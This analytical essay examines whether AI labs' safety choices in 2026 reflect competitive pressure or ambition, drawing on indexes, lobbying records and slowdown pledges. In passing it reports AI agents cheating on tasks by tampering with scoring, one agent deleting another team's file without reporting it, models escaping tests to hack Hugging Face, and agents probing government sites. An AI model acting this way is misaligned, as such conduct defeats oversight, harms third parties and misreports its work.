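| Heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research | Broadly, since most of the computing bill goes on research and development | Anthropic chose speed, through fear or ambition |
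| Dropping the promise to pause | Yes, though Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility | Either main explanation fits |
| A second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Amodei defends it on the same grounds | Depends on how much binding rules would have slowed Anthropic |
| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's hacking on a misconfiguration | Yes, since Anthropic later walked it back | Competition is a poor excuse |
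| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Yes, and Amodei concedes it could have been handled better | Anthropic wants to lead, possibly for the sake of safety |
| The draft bill | Partly, since Amodei concedes mistakes in how Anthropic handled it | Depends on the details of the bill |

The letter is Calvin's strongest example, because being candid about an accident would hardly slow a company down. Anthropic's answers to other questions about the incidents also left gaps. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or said how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. But legal caution could also explain Anthropic's reticence, rather than competition or a wish to win. The company was preparing to sell shares, and its lawyers may have wanted it to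 admit as little as possible.

Amodei's examples are useful evidence of motive only if they reduced Anthropic's chance of winning. Refusing to sell to companies based in China loses customers, but it also keeps Anthropic's best models from Chinese competitors. The export controls that Anthropic supports also hurt those competitors. An ambitious company could give 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund without falling behind. Publishing long safety reports and an essay on AI policy requires little sacrifice. How much Anthropic risked by supporting state laws depends on what those laws would have required.

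The Mythos delay is stronger evidence, and so are the biological safeguards that rivals used as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic also lost government business through its clash with the Department of War. It was defending limits on particular uses, not refusing to work with the military. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company's stand probably also appealed to some customers and recruits.

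Amodei noted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of his decisions. He is right that treating every such suggestion as proof would be unfair. The same caution applies to Calvin's examples, most of which also fit several motives.

Neither list gives the total number of decisions its author could have chosen from. Suppose Anthropic made 100 important safety decisions in a year. Calvin could find nine lapses even if the company was careful in 91 of them, and Amodei could find nine good examples even if it was careful in only nine. Two lists of nine therefore fit a company that is careful anywhere between 9% and 91% of the time. They show that Anthropic is sometimes careful and sometimes careless, which few people had disputed.

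Calvin's method is better for testing specific excuses, because a single failure to take a cheap precaution is enough to show that competition does not explain everything. Amodei's method is better for answering the charge that Anthropic never gives up business for safety, which one expensive decision can refute. To judge how the company usually behaves, someone would have to apply the same questions to all its decisions, and preferably to its rivals' as well.

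### Companies under the same pressure

The Future of Life Institute does this for nine companies. Its July 2026 index used 37 indicators in six areas, based on public material up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company and the institute averaged their grades. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received an F.

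The reviewers could weight the indicators however they chose, and they had more to reward in companies that disclosed more. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). The graders are also not neutral about the industry. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and one of the seven experts founded Encode, where Calvin works. This makes Anthropic's first place more credible, because bias among the graders would probably have counted against it.

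If rivalry alone set the level of care, companies competing for the same customers and researchers should behave much alike, but their scores vary widely. That variation is evidence against the simplest version of the constraint view, in which any company in the same market would have cut the same precautions. It doesn't show that the companies have different preferences, though, because competition affects a leading company and a company that is behind differently.

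In the standard race model, five teams that each know only their own capability, *c*, and have an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of *c*/3. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.1. The stronger team takes three times as much care, although both want the same things and face the same rivals.

Anthropic may therefore look careful because it is doing well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was "currently winning that AI race" and had been profitable for two quarters when Amodei called for a slowdown. However, its market position can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also came first in the institute's original index in 2024, when it was much smaller than OpenAI.

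Wealth explains the differences even less well. Google and Meta earn enormous profits from advertising and could more easily afford to lose a few months of AI revenue than Anthropic could in 2024, yet Anthropic has outscored both. Meta rose in the rankings with a more detailed safety policy and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, neither of which required competition to ease. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, although Elon Musk, the world's richest person, could have paid for one.

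Skill is harder to rule out, especially in tests of the models themselves. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

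The table shows results for seven models. The results for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
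| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. The company's attitude to safety can hardly have varied that much between models, so training methods, model size and model age probably matter a great deal. Customers also dislike agents that cheat, so an ambitious company has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. OpenAI's low rates are therefore good evidence that it can train reliable agents, but weak evidence that it would accept a competitive disadvantage for safety.

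The results also differ from the index, in which Anthropic ranked above OpenAI, and from CA23's judgement that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. The measures cover different things, and any test of cheating can miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A small difference between two models may not mean much, but the difference between a rate of 1% and a rate of 50% almost certainly does.

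The companies look most alike on the precautions that would set them back most. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold, and some now attach conditions that mention competitors. No company scored above C− for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Competition would explain why companies differ over whistleblowing policies but not over pausing, since only a pause would put them far behind their rivals. The low marks for existential safety are weaker evidence of competition's effect, because no company yet knows how to control an AI much smarter than people, and none would know even without rivals.

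## How developers act on laws that would bind their rivals too

A pause is the precaution that developers most often say they can't take alone. A law could remove that difficulty by putting the same limits on every company, so a developer held back only by its rivals should welcome a strict one. It should also want the law to be hard to evade, because a rival that cheated would put it under the same competitive pressure as before.

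In the two-developer game, both kinds of developer prefer joint care (worth 4 to the constrained one and 3 to the ambitious one) to a joint race (worth 2 to either), so support for such a law barely distinguishes them. Opposition is more informative. Suppose a joint race has one winner, which gets what it would have got by racing alone, and the loser gets what it would have got by being the only careful one. If *q* is a developer's own chance of winning, the race is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* to the ambitious developer, which is more than the 3 it gets under the law when *q* is above 2/3. The race is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* to the constrained developer. That is at most 3, and the law is worth 4 to it, so it prefers the law however likely it is to win. On these numbers, only an ambitious developer that is fairly confident of winning would oppose a law that binds everyone.

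Few laws bind everyone, though. Let *u* be the chance that a rival beyond the law's reach, perhaps in China, races ahead while the developer has to take care. The law is then worth 4 − 3*u* to the constrained developer and 3 − 2*u* to the ambitious one. The ambitious developer turns against it when *u* passes 1/2, and the constrained one when *u* passes 2/3. A company nearly certain that its foreign competitors will ignore the rules can therefore oppose the law whatever its motives.

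### Positions on state, European and federal law

The first serious test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It covered any such developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so OpenAI would not have lost ground to Google by complying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses.

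The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
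| Google | Opposed it | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed it | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter |

OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should set rules on catastrophic risk and that SB 1047 might drive companies out of California. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and mainly required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI opposed that bill too, so the harsher parts of SB 1047 probably don't explain all of its earlier opposition. Its objection to state rules would apply to both bills.

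In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. The request came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The law did not require OpenAI to report this, because its rules did not cover models still in testing. OpenAI wanted the rules to cover models in training or evaluation and to include a duty to watch for serious incidents.

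That rule is stricter, and it would have covered OpenAI's own accident. But the company defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would not seem to cover a model that quietly sabotaged its developer's own safety research. OpenAI had also already received the bad publicity for the July incident, so it had less to lose from a duty to report the next one than it would have had a year earlier.

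Anthropic has supported more of these laws than its rivals have, usually after some hesitation. In 2024 it asked California to amend SB 1047 to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It got much of what it wanted and gave the amended bill a lukewarm endorsement. It endorsed SB 53 before the law passed. When New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still counts RAISE, SB 53 and an Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws Anthropic helped to pass.

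Amodei explains the early caution by saying that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he was asking for mandatory testing and a government power to block models. The change is coherent given what Mythos had shown in between, but Anthropic had still spent 2024 trying to weaken a power of the same general kind it later requested.

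Google has mostly accepted rules once they were hard to avoid. It signed the European code while warning that the AI Act could slow the technology in Europe. In March 2025, it asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models.

Meta's refusal to sign the European code is difficult to blame on competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed or were about to, and developers who say competition constrains them say they are waiting for rivals to accept the same rules. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. That may be true of the copyright chapter, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. A low estimate of the risk would explain Meta's choice at least as well as ambition. Later that year, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Meta called the law a positive step.

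Musk supported California's SB 1047 even though xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. His support could reflect concern for safety or a desire to win, because xAI was well behind OpenAI and Google at the time, and a law that slows everybody down helps an ambitious developer that is unlikely to win otherwise. In December 2025, xAI sued to overturn a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

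Proposals to override state laws divide the companies more clearly. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years without setting national rules in its place. Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for the ban, and OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state rules. Amodei wrote publicly against the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Because the ban would not have eased the competition between developers, a company that wanted help in taking more care had little reason to back it, though it might reasonably have wanted one national rule instead of fifty state ones.

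More recent proposals do offer something in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill, released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would override (legally, "preempt") state laws on AI development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI judged it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it overrode so much (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). An advocate of strict rules, or in principle a developer, could therefore oppose the bill in good faith.

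### Political money

Developers and their executives also pay for election campaigns. The largest fund devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections by February 2026. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

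Leading the Future campaigns for a single national standard. Giving it money doesn't by itself show that a donor wants to race, since such a standard could bind every developer. The fund's choice of opponent is more telling. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. RAISE applies to all the large developers, and OpenAI welcomed it when the governor signed it in December 2025. Only weeks earlier, the fund, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was financing, had announced its campaign against Bores. OpenAI says that it doesn't pay for such funds itself and that Brockman spends his own money, but he also helps run the company.

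Anthropic donated to the side one would expect a constrained developer to support. But the donation was about 0.015% of the $131 billion the company later reported having, so it is better evidence of which laws Anthropic wanted than of how much it would give up for them. Musk's political spending was far larger than all of this, at more than $250 million in the 2024 elections, but most of it went towards electing Donald Trump and is almost no evidence of his position on AI laws.

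### OpenAI and the Massachusetts audits

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent reviews of leading AI labs' frontier models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. No other state requires this, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). The reviewers would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to stop a model's development. 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese summary of the dispute, adds that the rule would cover only labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that fines could reach $3 million, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying local legislators.

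Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. It wanted states to copy Illinois, where an outside auditor checks once a year whether a lab is following its own safety guidelines and making the disclosures the law requires. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts one to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side.

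Early in September, Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores is not neutral, since a fund co-financed by OpenAI's president had campaigned against him. But Fowler's objections were already on record, so the disagreement is about what OpenAI's lobbying meant.

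OpenAI replied in the same article that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that the company had no such policy yet. The reply did not address the complaint, which was about audits rather than incident reporting.

Fowler's argument deserves consideration, since reviewing a powerful model three times a year would take staff time, and an evaluator who found a serious flaw might well delay a useful product. But the largest competitors would face the same reviews, so OpenAI would not fall behind Anthropic or Google by accepting them. Fowler did not base his case on China, either. He also made the reasonable point that different rules in different states cause confusion, but copying Illinois would fix this by adopting a weaker check. Under the Illinois law,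 a lab with undemanding guidelines can pass by following them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) notes that in Massachusetts the outside organisations would use their own guidelines.

On 15 September, about a week after Bores's post, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement that outside groups assess AI developers. The endorsement refutes the charge that OpenAI opposes every mandatory audit, and it is consistent with the company's 2024 statements about leaving the matter to the federal government.

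A company that wanted to avoid audits for as long as possible might also support the slower federal bill and oppose the faster state one. The federal bill may take years to pass, and it would override state laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A company worried only about inconsistency could accept the Massachusetts reviews on condition that they lapse once a federal requirement takes effect.

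The opportunity may be lost anyway. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers had been negotiating since 30 July, that the House version contained no AI provisions, and that the bill would die if they did not agree by 5 January 2027.

### The bill that leaked from Anthropic

Anthropic's support for strict rules looked much less straightforward after October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the company's representatives had been showing the draft to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) repeats a spokesperson's statement to Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe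 Congress should act on".

In his June essay on AI policy, Amodei had described the law he wanted. The table compares that description with the draft, using the accounts in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| Question | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
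|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who sets the standards for evaluators? | The government, at least for private bodies | Nobody, and the Commerce Department could not set any later |
| Who can block a model? | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
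| When? | When the model poses unacceptable risks | When the risk is foreseeable and imminent and involves over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people |

The developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Garages that tested vehicle emissions faced the same temptation, and they passed polluting cars more often where they had more competitors.

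In court, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. No other federal agency could have suspended a model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim's examples are SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, three laws that Amodei had said Anthropic helped to pass. The draft would presumably also have overridden the Massachusetts reviews, which Anthropic had praised in August. Laws on child safety and civil rights would have remained in force, but state legislatures and courts could no longer have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin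 concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules on company security and ways to deal with models that escape or automate AI research. He still thinks the draft is weaker overall, mainly because the FRONTIER Act requires standards and licences for evaluators and makes it easier to block a model.

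Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's published framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped for. He said, correctly, that the damage thresholds came from California law. He considered the power to halt a model substantial and thought it needed protection against abuse, but did not want the bar set so high that nobody ever used it. He also said that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass an AI law that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

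Cimino called the language on preemption "not precise enough" and agreed to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He noted that workplace safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. He thought a danger as irreversible as losing control of AI called for at least that much speed.

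The need to bargain with reluctant legislators doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's draft wasn't stronger. Negotiators normally open with more than they expect to get, but Anthropic proposed less than a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress had already introduced, and that bill also overrode state laws.

Fear of the government explains more. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June a dispute with officials had taken its most powerful products offline. That gave the company good reason to want judges to check the executive branch, and to keep other agencies from suspending its models. But the clauses that let evaluators certify themselves and permanently ban federal standards mainly make things easier for developers. Self-certification offers no protection against a vindictive official, and neither does the ban, at least if Congress could have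 written safeguards into the standards instead.

On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and had made the language on preemption too broad. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed. If he is right, the people at Anthropic who deal with Congress want something different from the chief executive. The draft would still be a serious lapse, because legislators vote on texts and Anthropic's staff had been showing them this one.

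Amodei had already set out a stricter position on 30 November. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Amodei listed five things a federal law should contain, including audits, evaluators with employee-level access, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

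The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, but the position is incompatible with the October draft. It came six weeks after the leak, when defending the draft had become embarrassing, so it is weaker evidence. But Amodei had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025, before there was any such embarrassment. The evaluators' duties and states' powers listed in the next text Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence than either essay.

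### Whether support is a way to burden competitors

Critics on the other side think Anthropic wants too much regulation. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that a company promotes rules it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked draft from late 2025 that blamed laws such as California's on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". David Sacks, who has accused Amodei of the same thing, has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more than large companies.

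Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a smaller company. If three outside reviews a year cost $5 million, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and only 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. But a company aiming to crush start-ups would want the law to cover them, and the Massachusetts proposal exempts every lab with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic's largest competitors would have to comply, and could easily pay.

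Anthropic might still gain an advantage over those large competitors. It has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so an audit requirement would change its practices less than Meta's. This motive is harder to rule out, because a company that sincerely believes in a precaution will usually adopt it early and then ask for a law, as would a company pursuing a race to the top. Observers can distinguish sincere belief from the pursuit of advantage only when a company supports a duty that it does not yet meet, or one that would hurt it more than its rivals.

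The October draft fits the accusation of regulatory capture much better if the aim was to displace stricter rules with lenient ones that the company wrote for itself. It fits the usual version of the accusation badly, because a company trying to burden its rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to let evaluators certify themselves. Lenient rules would benefit OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so this kind of capture implies a wish to avoid restraint more than a wish to beat any particular rival.

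### When opposition is reasonable

A developer that opposes a bill because it is badly written can name the clauses it wants changed and support the bill once that is done. Anthropic did roughly this with SB 1047, though without enthusiasm. Its rivals' opposition to the bill is harder to test, because Newsom vetoed it and they never had to comply with the final version.

Worry about foreign competitors can justify opposing a law that would slow American companies a lot. It is a weak reason to oppose a duty to publish a safety policy or report an accident, because neither would give a Chinese company much time to catch up. In the two-developer game, the chance *u* that a foreign rival takes the lead because of the law should be small for such duties. A company that cites competition with China to oppose them as readily as it would to oppose a pause is probably not thinking about the duties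 at all. The argument also applies equally to all American developers, so it can't explain why Anthropic supported the Massachusetts reviews and OpenAI did not.

Most of this lobbying happens in private. The public learned what Anthropic had proposed to Congress from a leak, and OpenAI and Google may have circulated drafts that have not leaked. Judging Anthropic by its private text and the others by their public statements would be unfair to Anthropic. Any of these companies could show what it lobbied for by publishing the amendments it sends to legislators, and doing so would not put it at a competitive disadvantage.

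## What developers did after their rivals endorsed a slowdown in 2026

A developer's motive is easiest to see when its rivals offer to hold back, which none had done before 2026. Between June and September of that year, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said publicly that AI development should slow down, or at least that the world should have a way to slow it. If only competition was stopping these companies from taking more care, and they believed one another, they should then have started to slow down.

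The effect of the endorsements is hard to isolate because other events in the same months could have changed how developers behaved, whatever their rivals had said. OpenAI lost control of some of its models, the US government restricted several releases, midterm elections approached, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares.

### Calls for a brake that did not exist yet

Anthropic spoke first, in early June. In *When AI builds itself*, it described how it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and warned that a system able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Anthropic added that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible.

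The following week OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In the same post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that one of the company's main goals was to build an automated AI researcher.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of 28 July, was just as careful. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The published list has 1,171 names, slightly fewer than the press reported. Amodei signed, as did at least four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. None of the first 20 signatories listed was from xAI.

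The signers wanted the option of a pause, but their statement did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". A developer constrained by competition needs that option, but an ambitious developer can also ask for it safely because nobody has built the mechanisms for a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than most signers and wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

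Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But three weeks later, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026).

OpenAI's existing safety policy may have obliged it to pause. The policy promises to halt development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until the company has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. If the incident did not reach that level, OpenAI was doing more than it had promised.

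OpenAI's rivals could have used its pause to slow down too, but none appears to have announced a matching pause. A rival that wanted to race would have been glad to continue while OpenAI held back. But one constrained by competition might also have kept going, because it could not see how much training OpenAI had stopped or for how long, and OpenAI had launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September.

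### The endorsements of 12 September

Pressure on the companies grew in early September. On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the labs to negotiate the framework jointly and make it verifiable by third parties. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. By September 11, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

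Amodei published his essay on pacing the next morning. It sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
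3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the second and third depend on other people. Amodei also defined pacing fairly loosely. He wrote that it meant taking "adequate time to align and safeguard" the models and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

Musk replied first, within about an hour, writing that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Altman made the most specific promise of the three. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

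Musk had stayed out of the summer's calls for a slowdown. He had signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI, so his signature was a poor predictor of what he would do next.

The three men also had a political reason to endorse the essay, unrelated to whether they trusted one another. As Berkowitz observed, legislators were looking for ways to crack down on AI 51 days before the midterms, and putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to influence the terms of any crackdown. An ambitious developer therefore had good reason to pretend to welcome the essay, while one constrained by competition would have welcomed it anyway.

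### Sacks's challenge

Late that night, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks posted a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for pacing would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the election season.

Sacks deserves credit for saying in advance what he would count as evidence, which few participants in this dispute have done. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. His statement makes Sacks's challenge harder to avoid, because OpenAI can't easily blame the lack of either for what it fails to do alone.

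But Sacks was wrong that inaction would have settled whether competition was holding a developer back. A developer held back by competition would want a law and do little without one. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance that a company was constrained would have fallen only from 50% to 42% if it had done nothing.

He also set no deadline and did not say how much pacing would be enough, so both sides can claim they were right. And he was daring the companies to do something he considered harmful, since he spread the argument that same day that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up.

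### What the companies did next

The table lists the main acts that followed the endorsements, with the reason each kind of developer would have had for them.

| Date (2026) | Act | Constrained developer's reason | Ambitious developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | OpenAI says it will not go public this year | Private companies face less pressure to grow quickly | It can keep training while it waits for a better price |
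| By 27 September | OpenAI pauses training for the second time | The incident showed that its controls were too weak | Another accident could ruin it |
| By November | Anthropic begins working with embedded evaluators | Rivals can trust it only if someone checks | They please legislators without using up its lead |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | It needs revenue while rivals keep releasing models | It wants the market |
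| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | It needs money to keep up | It needs money to pull ahead |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next training run | It wants time for safety work and can afford six weeks | It gains a good reputation for a small loss |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence | A shared limit would ease the race | A distant limit restricts nothing today |

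Either an ambitious developer or a constrained one could plausibly have done everything in the table. The two share offerings are the least informative. Altman postponed OpenAI's, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better while private. That is reasonable, but he postponed selling shares, not training a model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since AI stocks fell in the week after the endorsements, as Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

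Developers kept releasing new models. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 in November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Amodei had defined pacing so loosely that neither release broke a promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies delayed either model.

### OpenAI's second pause

The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported on 27 September that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models amid growing reports of misbehaving AI agents. Some agents had examined government websites in ways the company did not expect. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months.

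The endorsements may not have caused OpenAI's pause, even though it came two weeks after rivals had agreed to slow down. OpenAI had already paused in August without any such agreement, and both times it was reacting to an accident. A company that discovers it can't contain its models has a selfish reason to stop until it can.

OpenAI may also have been short of computing power. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra was straining the company's capacity and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers. Nobody outside the company knows whether that influenced the decision, but a possible commercial motive makes the pause weaker evidence of caution.

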